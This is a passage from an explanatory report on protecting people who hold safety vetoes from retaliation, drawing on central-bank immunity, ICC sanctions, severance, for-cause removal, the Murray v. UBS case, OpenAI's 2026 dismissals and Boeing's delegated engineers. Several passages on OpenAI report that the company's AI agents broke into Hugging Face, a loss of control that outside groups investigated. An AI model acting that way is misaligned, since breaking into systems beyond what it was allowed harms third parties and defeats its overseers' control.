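Dal Bó and colleagues use Argentina's central bank in 2002 as an example. The economy had collapsed, the banking system was in crisis, and because the courts were weak, commercial banks found it easy to sue the regulators whose decisions hurt them. The IMF's key request in its negotiations with Argentina was immunity for the central bank's president and directors. Mario Blejer, the bank's president, publicly requested this immunity while two seats on the directorate were empty, but Congress rejected the request.

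The economists Gale and Vives, whom Dal Bó and colleagues quote, pointed out that such lawsuits may lead a supervisor without legal protection to let a bank in serious trouble carry on, or even to help it. That amounts to not using a veto. Argentina never tried the immunity that Blejer wanted, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't test whether immunity would have solved it.

### Protection for good faith

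The Basel Core Principles are the international standard for bank supervision. Under Principle 2, in the version Khan quotes, the law should protect supervisors and their staff against lawsuits over their actions and omissions in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to exclude corrupt officials. Covering omissions matters for a veto because a reviewer who withholds an approval may be sued for failing to act.

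The principle separately requires protection against the costs of a legal defence. A court may have to decide whether a supervisor acted in good faith, and legal fees have to be paid before it rules. In its guidance on failing banks, the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI, 2010) likewise counts immunity, legal defence and indemnity as forms of legal protection, and extends them to former employees.

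Many central bank laws provide less than this. Khan examined 143 of them and found that 76 mentioned liability. Of these, 43 limited it, 20 used good or bad faith as the test, and 33 gave no test. Only 18 of the laws explicitly provided for an indemnity. Khan looked only at central bank laws and constitutions, so some officials may have protection under other laws. More recently, Central Banking's *Governors still lack immunity* (2026) reported that 44 of 64 central banks said their governors had no immunity, and another eight said theirs had partial immunity.

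A law can also make objecting safer than approving. If South Korea's Monetary Policy Committee damages the central bank deliberately or through negligence, every member present at the meeting is personally liable, except those who clearly dissented. A similar rule for a safety committee would raise *m*, the cost of approving, without raising the cost of refusing. This might help if the committee approves too readily, but timid members could protect themselves by dissenting from everything.

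### Sanctions on international judges

An employer can't compensate for every loss, even with unlimited money. Since 2025 the United States has imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Like people who hold safety vetoes, they face punishment for official decisions that a powerful party dislikes. *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (Psaledakis, 2026) describes the measures as retaliation for an arrest warrant against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and an earlier decision to open a case into alleged war crimes by US troops in Afghanistan. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the court.

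The United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, in August 2025, five years after she joined a ruling that allowed the Afghanistan investigation. According to *There Are No Bricks Here* (Amos, 2026), she lost all her credit cards, including those from Dutch and Canadian banks. The sanctions bind only American companies, but European banks that do business in the United States often do more than they have to.

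Prost still has a debit card and limited banking, but she never knows whether a transfer will go through. Twice she sent euros from the Netherlands to Britain and the money got stuck. She learned by email that she would have to apply to the US Treasury for a licence to get it back, which she refuses to do. When a payment for a $15 French road toll failed, a debt collector pursued her. Another judge, Nicolas Guillou, can't use most digital services, and online orders can fail if an American company such as UPS is involved, Euronews (2026) reported.

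Sanctions also hurt judges' families. Prost said that an American married to a sanctioned judge needs a licence to go on living with them, and that colleagues' children lost their US visas. The court could pay Prost's toll bill or her lawyers, but only governments could issue a visa or make a foreign bank accept her money, and Prost wants European governments to do more.

By early December 2026, the United States had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges. All nine had worked on Afghanistan or on Israel and Palestine. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, was sanctioned in August, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself, with what Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) calls a six-month ultimatum. Treasury licences let the court keep working, but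 the Treasury can withdraw them at any time.

Prost and two other judges sued in June 2026, arguing in *Prost v. Trump* (2026) that the sanctions were unlawful. A judge in New York has dismissed most of their claims, including the challenge to the president's order itself, but their claim that the order can't properly apply to judges remains. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* that a federal judge ruled in a separate case on 23 November that the government may not punish Americans for sharing evidence with the ICC. That ruling helps people who work with the judges but doesn't remove any judge from the sanctions list.

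Prost told Amos that advertised posts still attract thousands of applicants despite the sanctions, and that one candidate for judge wanted the job more because of them. But the pool of candidates for six new judges was smaller than usual. Colombia and Tanzania withdrew their candidates, which Prost thinks was probably due to US pressure.

### Guaranteed severance

An indemnity pays nothing to an engineer who loses their job but isn't sued. Guaranteed severance, which the employer agrees in advance to pay if it dismisses the engineer, replaces some of the lost salary.

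The right amount depends on how long the holder is likely to be out of work. In the careers Dey and colleagues traced, the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, so a year's salary would roughly have covered the gap. Kenny and Fotaki's respondents who spent time out of work were out for three and a half years on average, so the same payment would have left two and a half years uncovered.

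In the earlier example, a holder with 100,000 dollars to lose and an 80% chance of punishment had an expected loss of 80,000, and approved because *m* was only 50,000. If the punishment is dismissal and severance pays 60,000, the expected loss falls to 32,000, which is below *m*, so the holder refuses.

The contract has to specify who decides whether the severance is due. Employers often refuse to pay it to someone they dismiss for misconduct, so a company that wants to save money has a reason to look for misconduct. An independent arbitrator could decide, and the money could be held in a separate account until then. The contract should also cover people who resign because the employer has made their work unbearable. Roger Boisjoly, for instance, left Thiokol on sick leave and was never formally dismissed.

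Severance makes dismissal more expensive, which may discourage it. But a company that expects a product to earn billions may readily pay a year's salary to remove the person blocking it.

### Pay that the company can take back

Companies often pay severance only to people who sign an exit agreement, which may forbid them to criticise the company. In 2024 OpenAI put a similar condition on vested equity, a stake in the company that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had already earned by working there. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how he risked losing nearly 2 million dollars of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

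With that much at stake, even a threat that is unlikely to be carried out can strongly influence a decision. A holder whose *m* is 50,000 dollars would approve an unsafe product if refusing carried more than a 2.5% chance of losing 2 million dollars. The law offered Kokotajlo little protection, and he kept his equity because of publicity. Someone with a less newsworthy story, or with children and a mortgage, might reasonably have signed.

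In May 2024 OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic's commitment on such clauses is narrower and covers only raising safety concerns. Former employees of either company can therefore probably criticise its safety practices in public, though they must still keep trade secrets. Exit agreements are usually private, so it is hard to know what other AI companies ask people to sign, or what an individual settlement contains.

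California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from using contracts to prevent certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars of damage. A US Senate bill, still a proposal in August 2026, would protect AI employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it breaks a law. Neither measure would give a former safety lead a general right to explain a refusal to the press.

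A veto-holder's contract should say that vested pay belongs to them whatever they later sign or say. In a private company, it should also guarantee them a place in any share sale the company arranges, because staff often have no other way to sell. Being left out of these sales can make someone's shares almost useless to them even though they still own them.

Unvested shares are harder to protect. If a veto-holder is due to earn $2 million of shares in equal parts over four years and the company dismisses them after two, they lose $1 million. The contract could make all the shares vest on dismissal. But even if nobody retaliates, owning shares gives a veto-holder a financial reason not to use the veto. If refusing to release a product lowers the share price by 5%, a veto-holder with $2 million of shares loses $100,000. Paying veto-holders entirely in cash avoids this, although an AI company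 may then have to offer a very high salary to attract good people.

### Why awards don't suit a veto

Awards can exceed lost income. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act can expect to receive about $140,000. Losing $5,500 to $6,500 a year for ten years adds up to $55,000 to $65,000, less than half that amount. But $140,000 is only about half the average total loss in Kenny and Fotaki's survey, and about 7% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The award arrives only when the case is over, while court judgments for debt were most common in the first year.

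Dey and colleagues argue that rewards for whistleblowers are important because they compensate them and keep them willing to share information. Rewards work for fraud because the government recovers money and can give the whistleblower a share. Refusing to approve an unsafe aircraft part recovers no money, and the organisation usually can't tell whether the refusal prevented an accident, so it would have to pay for the refusal itself rather than for its result.

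Suppose a reviewer receives 50,000 dollars for each refusal, and each refusal carries a 40% chance of losing 100,000. A reviewer who thinks a product is safe has no reason to fear approving it, and would do so if there were no payment. But the payment exceeds the average loss of 40,000 dollars, so the reviewer gains 10,000 on average by blocking a product they believe is safe. Even if the reviewer is too honest to do this, managers will suspect it, and every justified refusal becomes easier to dismiss. Paying only for faults that someone else confirms would be better, but would still encourage reviewers to look for many small, provable faults and neglect a large, uncertain danger.

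If an employer owes severance for any dismissal without proven misconduct, whatever the veto holder decided, the holder gains nothing by refusing a safe product unless they want to be dismissed. Very generous severance could make them want that, so it should replace lost income and not much more.

An extra 20,000 dollars a year in salary may persuade a good engineer to take a risky post, and they may save some of it. But a higher salary does little to change a particular decision, because the veto holder gets the money whether they approve or refuse. The exception is when dismissal would end the salary, since a higher one then gives the holder more to lose.

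A fixed term with guaranteed pay protects a reviewer's salary for the rest of the term if the employer dismisses them. A reviewer dismissed one year into a four-year term still receives the remaining three years' pay, whatever they decided. The protection shrinks as the term runs out, so a reviewer dismissed with one month left would receive only a month's pay. The contract could fix this by guaranteeing at least a year's salary on dismissal at any point in the term.

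## Protecting the holder's job

Job protection is meant to let a veto-holder keep their job and the power to refuse again, while severance compensates them for losing the job. Some protections, such as a fixed term or a rule that limits dismissal, are in place before the holder decides anything and lower *q*, the chance of punishment. The right to sue for retaliation helps mainly after the punishment, and a lawsuit may take years to recover part of *L*. The possibility of a lawsuit can also deter an employer, but only if the employer expects the holder to sue and have a decent chance of winning.

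### Dismissal only for cause

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A for-cause rule allows dismissal only for stated misconduct or neglect. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as the ABA Journal quotes it. Under that wording, voting against a merger that the president wanted was not grounds for removal.

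A list of grounds for dismissal is weak protection if the person who wants to dismiss the holder also decides whether a ground exists. The holder needs a chance to answer the accusation, and someone else has to judge it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

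A fixed term doesn't by itself prevent early dismissal, so it also needs a rule limiting removal. Even with such a rule, someone who hopes for a second term has an incentive to please whoever grants it, and electricity regulators with shorter terms seem to have been more reluctant to challenge companies. A single long term that can't be renewed removes that incentive, though the holder will still need another job afterwards unless they are close to retirement.

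Managers can also punish people whom they can't dismiss. If a project manager withholds a veto-holder's annual bonus of 40,000 dollars for two years, the holder loses 80,000 dollars, and the company can call it an ordinary judgement about performance. Someone whose own pay doesn't depend on the launch date should therefore decide the holder's bonus, promotion and assignments. Moving these decisions to another department isn't enough if that department just copies the project manager's appraisal.

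### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other Democrat in March 2025 without giving a cause. A federal judge reinstated Slaughter and an appeals court upheld that decision, but the Supreme Court put her reinstatement on hold and then ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026. The majority argued that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the president must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

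The Supreme Court majority counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power. A commission that refuses to approve a company's product is probably exercising it too. The president can now likely dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that these include agencies that protect people from unsafe products such as toys, where Trump had also dismissed Democratic members.

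The Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. A new safety agency could hardly have a comparable tradition.

Many government veto-holders rank below a commissioner, as Frances Kelsey did. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials appointed by the head of an agency, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect civil servants' job protection. The ruling therefore makes a drug reviewer's legal position less certain, though it did not remove the reviewer's job protection.

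The majority's concern about accountability is partly valid for safety vetoes. A holder whom nobody can remove may block good products for years out of stubbornness or a grudge. Removal for cause deals with this only if the grounds include persistently bad work and someone competent is willing to judge that work.

Congress can still write rules about how a commission votes, such as a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. A quorum's effect on safety depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose a five-member commission needs three members to act and the president dismisses three. If products need the commission's approval, it can't approve any until the Senate confirms a new member. If products go on sale unless the commission objects, the president has disabled the veto, because the commission can no longer object.

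Congress could also require more than a simple majority, which on many commissions would mean that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. This protection is stronger if the law sets a fixed number of votes rather than a fraction of the members present. If a five-member commission needs four fifths of those present, dismissing the two minority members lets the other three approve anything they agree on, which they couldn't do if the law required four votes.

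### What a company can copy

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so a private company can still promise not to dismiss someone without cause. A contract for a veto-holder could include these terms:

- The company states its grounds for dismissal in writing and with evidence, and a refusal made in good faith is never one of them.
- An arbitrator or a committee of outside directors hears both sides before the dismissal takes effect.
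- The holder keeps their pay during an investigation, and a deputy from outside the project exercises the veto if the holder can't.
- The same protection covers demotion, a cut in pay and a transfer to other work.

Without the deputy, a manager could open an investigation a week before a launch, suspend the holder, get the project approved and then clear the holder of wrongdoing.

If an employer breaks a contract that protects the holder's job, courts in the United States rarely order it to take the holder back. They normally award money instead, so a company that wants the holder gone badly enough can break the contract and pay what amounts to severance.

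A charter or bylaw provision that lets only a committee of outside directors remove the safety lead may work better than protection that depends on a court. If the chief executive tried to dismiss the safety lead, the dismissal would have no effect inside the company. This protection depends on whether the directors are willing to stand up to the chief executive, and on who can replace them. The directors who removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 had the formal power to do so, but he returned after pressure from the staff and the main investor.

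The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives some job protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint. These officers report to the highest level of management, and their employer may not dismiss or penalise them for performing their tasks. Penalties can include withholding a promotion. The officers advise and monitor but generally have no veto. Employers can still dismiss them for other reasons, so there may be disputes over whether the stated reason is a pretext.

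### How a retaliation claim works

Once an employer has punished someone, that person needs a law that forbids the punishment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of securities law. Sullivan & Cromwell's *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies the Burden of Proof for Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Claims* lists what counts as punishment. Employees must first complain to the Labor Department, but can take the case to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days.

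The best-known recent claim is Trevor Murray's. He wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, which fired him in 2012 after about a year. According to Claims Journal (2022), Murray alleged that managers and colleagues had tried for a long time to get him to write more optimistic reports. His position was a little like a veto-holder's, since his reports were supposed to be independent and the bank wanted his name on a conclusion he didn't accept. His claim had to pass through four steps.

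1. The employee must have done something that the law protects. Murray had refused to publish misleading research and had also complained about the pressure, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, described the protected act as reporting violations.
2. The employer must have punished the employee. Dismissal plainly counts, as do demotion, suspension, threats and harassment.
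3. The employee must show that the protected act was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. They need to convince the jury only that this is more likely than not.
4. The employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. UBS said that it dismissed Murray in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, Carrier Management (2024) reported.

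Because the first step emphasizes reporting, a veto-holder who merely declines to sign may have done nothing that the statute protects. It is safer to turn the refusal into a report by sending a manager with the power to act a short, dated memo that names the danger and the rule it would break.

The third and fourth steps together favour the employee more than an ordinary lawsuit does. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that a report played some part in a dismissal, but a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the employee had to prove that they would otherwise have kept their job, they would lose, because the chance of that is only 40%. Under the contributing-factor test, the 70% chance is enough to pass the third step. The company then has to prove its defence by "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but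 if it means about 75%, the company's 60% is too low and the employee wins.

About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). The test is in a section of the US code written for people who report dangers in aviation.

### Fourteen years of *Murray v. UBS*

Murray's lawsuit shows how much can go wrong even for a claimant who persuades a jury.

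| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | UBS fires Murray |
| 2014 | The case reaches federal court |
| 2017 | A jury finds for Murray |
| 2022 | The appeals court throws out the verdict |
| 2024 | The Supreme Court reverses the appeals court |
| 2025 | The appeals court throws out the verdict again, on different grounds |
| 2026 | A judge orders a full retrial |

In 2022 the appeals court said the jury needed to decide whether UBS meant to retaliate. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, so an employee doesn't need evidence that a manager was hostile. This matters in a veto dispute because a manager may like a reviewer and still dismiss them, having decided that the project needs someone more flexible. The reviewer's refusal has then contributed to the dismissal.

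The next argument was about the word "contributing". The trial judge had told the jury that Murray's reporting was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the appeals court objected that a contributing factor must actually help cause the dismissal.

In an invented example, a company dismisses everyone who scores below 60 in an appraisal. An analyst is due to get 50, but an annoyed manager takes off ten points because the analyst reported a problem. Lowering a score tends to lead to dismissal, but this analyst would have been dismissed anyway. The analyst would probably pass the third step under the trial judge's wording and fail it under the appeals court's. The company should win either way, since it can show that 50 was already too low. But if it kept no record of the original score, under the stricter wording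 the analyst, rather than the company, would have to prove what would have happened without the deduction.

Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time. He said in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight federal appeals courts had adopted the looser definition that the Second Circuit rejected. The Court declined in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*), so the strength of a claim may still depend on where someone works. *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that a judge ordered the new trial in February 2026.

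The jury had awarded Murray $903,300, and UBS was also to pay $1.77 million for his legal bills. He lost both when the appeals court threw out the verdict in 2025. The bills were almost twice the award, so even a final victory would have left him far worse off if he had to pay his own lawyers.

One case can't show how often claimants win or how long a typical claim takes. Most disputes probably end much sooner, because the two sides settle or the employee gives up. But anyone deciding whether to refuse has to allow for a case like this one.

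In the earlier example, a holder faced an 80% chance of losing 100,000 dollars and approved because *m* was only 50,000. If a claim has a 40% chance of recovering the full 100,000, the average loss after a dismissal falls to 60,000. The expected loss from refusing is then 48,000, which is just below *m*, so the holder refuses. If a lawyer keeps a third of the award, the expected loss rises to about 59,000, and the holder approves again. These figures ignore the wait for the award, which can matter more than the lawyer's share to someone with a mortgage.

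### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Two disputes at OpenAI show how hard the third and fourth steps can be. In early January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

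OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This suggests that her view of the product was reasonable, but it is weak evidence about why she lost her job. The company's treatment of other employees would be better evidence. Retaliation would look less likely if employees at her level had opposed the launch just as strongly and kept their jobs, and more likely if the company usually responded to similar complaints of discrimination with a warning. Outsiders don't have the information to make either comparison.

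The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October describe different reasons for their dismissals. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that were investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. NPR quotes him as saying that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He told followers on X that talking to METR was his job, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

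Mikita Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Jasmine Wang said she was dismissed over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

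OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their safety recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development, and the July letter from AI company staff used it. OpenAI officially endorsed that letter, so her part in it is weak evidence of a motive to punish her.

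Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. In a separate incident, police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the company reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

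People use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy, so their use doesn't show which the researchers intended. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can prove what was sent.

The stated reason for Beiermeister's dismissal is separate from her objection, so a court would have to decide which of the two led to it. With Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI seems to object to some of the same conversations that the researchers regard as safety work. A court might quickly accept that those conversations contributed to the dismissals. It would then have to decide whether the law protects such conversations, and whether the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforces against everyone. Wang's case is closer to Beiermeister's.

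Constantin reports that on 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. In November the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused the company of putting growth before safety and testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The complaint relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so a win for the state won't by itself settle why the researchers lost their jobs.

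Veto-holders can learn some precautions from these disputes. They should get written permission to speak to outsiders, hand back access they no longer need and keep a record of the request, and follow the company's rules on messaging. An employer that wants outsiders to believe its reasons for dismissing someone in a safety post could have an independent person review those reasons before the dismissal, and give the reviewer the records of comparable cases.

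### Whether the AI laws cover a refusal

Laws written for AI staff mostly protect people who report a danger. A person who withholds approval gets much less from them.

| Law | Reports it protects | Does it protect a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain safety staff reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | Not expressly |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees reporting a suspected breach of law | Yes, if taking part would break a law |
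| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill | AI staff reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, even a lawful one | Probably only if the refusal is also a report |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers reporting breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Probably only if the refusal is also a report |

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, excludes many ordinary safety disputes. It would almost certainly exclude both Beiermeister's objection to adult mode and a refusal to release a chatbot that might harm thousands of vulnerable users one at a time.

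The dismissed researchers come closer to qualifying for protection, because they worked on safety and the Hugging Face attack involved a loss of control over AI agents. But SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, so it doesn't cover conversations with METR or Redwood Research. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies doesn't help them either, because they sent it after the company dismissed them, so it can't have caused the dismissal. They would need to point to a concern they raised before then.

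The Senate bill has a lower threshold, and a proposed amendment to the US defence bill uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard. The word "specific" could still be a problem, because a court might consider the danger described in an early warning too vague. According to the House letter, OpenAI executives dismissed warnings about weak oversight of model testing that came months before the Hugging Face attack. The warnings accurately described a missing safeguard, but nobody could yet have said which company the agents would attack or how. It would be odd for a law to protect such a warning only after the damage had happened.

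EU rules make the causal link easier to prove. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. This could decide a case in which the employer put nothing in writing. But the rules would probably be of little use to someone who works for an American company in California.

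For now, California's general whistleblower law may best protect a safety lead who exercises a veto. It forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in something that would break a law. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework says that a model needs a certain safeguard before release, releasing it without one would probably break SB 53, and the safety lead could refuse on that basis. The safety lead can't make this argument if the framework leaves everything to the company's judgement, and so has a personal interest in how precisely the company words it.

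An older law, the US Federal Railroad Safety Act, protects a veto directly. It forbids a railway to punish an employee for refusing to authorise the use of equipment or track they are responsible for inspecting or repairing, if they believe it to be hazardous. The refusal must be in good faith, with no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person would have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An inspector looking at a cracked rail can often meet that last condition, but someone who doubts a drug or an AI model usually can't, because the harm may be months away and uncertain. A similar law for those jobs would have to protect any honest refusal within the holder's duties, even when the danger isn't imminent.

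## Testing whether the protection works, with Boeing as the example

A contract or law can promise to protect veto-holders, but someone has to check whether they believe it. Boeing is a useful example because surveys measured its delegated engineers' fear before and after the company redesigned their posts. Investigators have also examined the arrangement repeatedly since two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

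### Paid by Boeing, acting for the FAA

More than 1,000 Boeing employees can refuse the company's aircraft or designs on behalf of the FAA, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024. Some inspect parts and finished aircraft, while others approve designs or witness tests. When they do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.

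Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA relies on these engineers because it doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing aircraft itself. Many are also leading experts on the systems they check. But some help design a system for Boeing and then approve it for the FAA, so refusing approval can mean rejecting their own team's work.

### Four surveys of the engineers

Boeing surveyed the engineers in November 2016, a few months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Of the more than 520 who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role. Tangel and Pasztor (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that 29% were concerned about the consequences of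 reporting such pressure.

The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. When its members asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he stressed that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, which doesn't show whether they were afraid to report it.

The later figures come from AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a reprint of a 2022 Seattle Times article.

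| Year | Who ran the survey | Pressure or interference | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% perceived undue pressure | 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% reported undue pressure | 37% were concerned about retaliation |
| 2021 | The FAA, with a sample of the engineers | 35% voiced concerns about their independence | No separate figure |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor, for Boeing | Just under 14% perceived interference | 24% were concerned about retaliation |

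The drop from 44% to 14% probably exaggerates the improvement. An engineer whose manager asks every morning when a form will be ready might call those questions undue pressure but not interference. The 2019 survey also took place in the year of the second crash, when people had good reason to think about pressure.

The group had also changed by 2022, because many experienced engineers left during the pandemic and Boeing appointed younger ones. Suppose 440 of 1,000 engineers have experienced pressure. If 300 people leave, including 200 of those 440, and newcomers who haven't experienced pressure replace them, the share falls from 44% to 24% without any manager behaving better.

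Some of the improvement was probably real. In 2022, 49% of the engineers said interference had eased and 6% said it had got worse. The other 45% saw no change, though some of them may never have had a problem. Asking engineers about the change avoids the problem of changed wording, but it relies on their memories.

Fear fell much less than reported interference. Boeing sent the 2022 survey to just over 1,000 engineers and 71% responded, so the 24% represents about 170 people. The true share could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the engineers who didn't respond were afraid, to 46%, if all of them were.

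Eugene Soltes, the professor who ran the survey, thought 24% fearing retaliation was close to normal, since about 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report the same fear. The engineers who perceived interference mostly gave examples from the past, which he attributed to lingering doubt among veterans who had not yet seen evidence that the culture had changed. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer who had worked with them, called it a terrible result that a quarter still feared retaliation after everything that had happened.

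Ordinary employees are a poor standard of comparison, though Soltes may well be right about why the engineers were afraid. Most employees will never have to report anything, whereas a delegated engineer may have to refuse something as part of the job. If ten engineers must each approve part of a design and each has an independent 24% chance of being afraid, there is a 94% chance that at least one is. That engineer may still refuse when necessary, but old fear can affect a new decision even after the threats have stopped.

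### The redesign and the expert panel

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which penalises interference with delegated engineers, also required an expert panel to review companies like Boeing. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of the delegated engineers' work from its design teams and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser the engineers could take concerns to. The 2022 survey took place that spring, so it can't show much about the ombudsperson's effect.

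The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. In 2024 it concluded that the redesign had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first when the company cuts staff. Some engineers had noticed their managers behaving differently towards them or had been given new assignments they hadn't asked for.

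Boeing had not put all of the redesign into practice. Engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could also be asked to investigate safety reports from their own staff.

The rules against interference also made some delegated engineers and their colleagues hesitant to discuss whether a design met the standards, and people could perceive a heated discussion as interference. Their hesitation may protect the engineers' independence, but it could also mean that the engineers learn about a fault later, when it is more expensive to correct.

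Furlough ranking is hard to monitor because a manager can lower someone's position years before it has any effect. Boeing's upcoming layoffs will provide a test. In November 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 5% of its commercial aircraft workforce, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing to cut commercial airplane workforce by about 5% amid production setbacks* (2026). Aero Crew News' *Boeing Won’t Say Whether More Commercial Layoffs Will Follow December Round* (2026) reports that Boeing has told its engineers' union that notices will go out on 9 December. Someone with access to the records could check whether engineers who had refused approvals were more likely to receive a notice.

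### Fines and restored powers

FAA investigations can document specific incidents, which surveys can't. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of about 1.25 million dollars in two cases involving Boeing's South Carolina plant. It alleged that some delegated staff had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that managers had put undue pressure on delegated staff or interfered with their work in 2018, 2019 and 2020. It also found that the staff had still done their duty before issuing certificates. The FAA says Boeing agreed to pay 1.21 million dollars to settle both cases.

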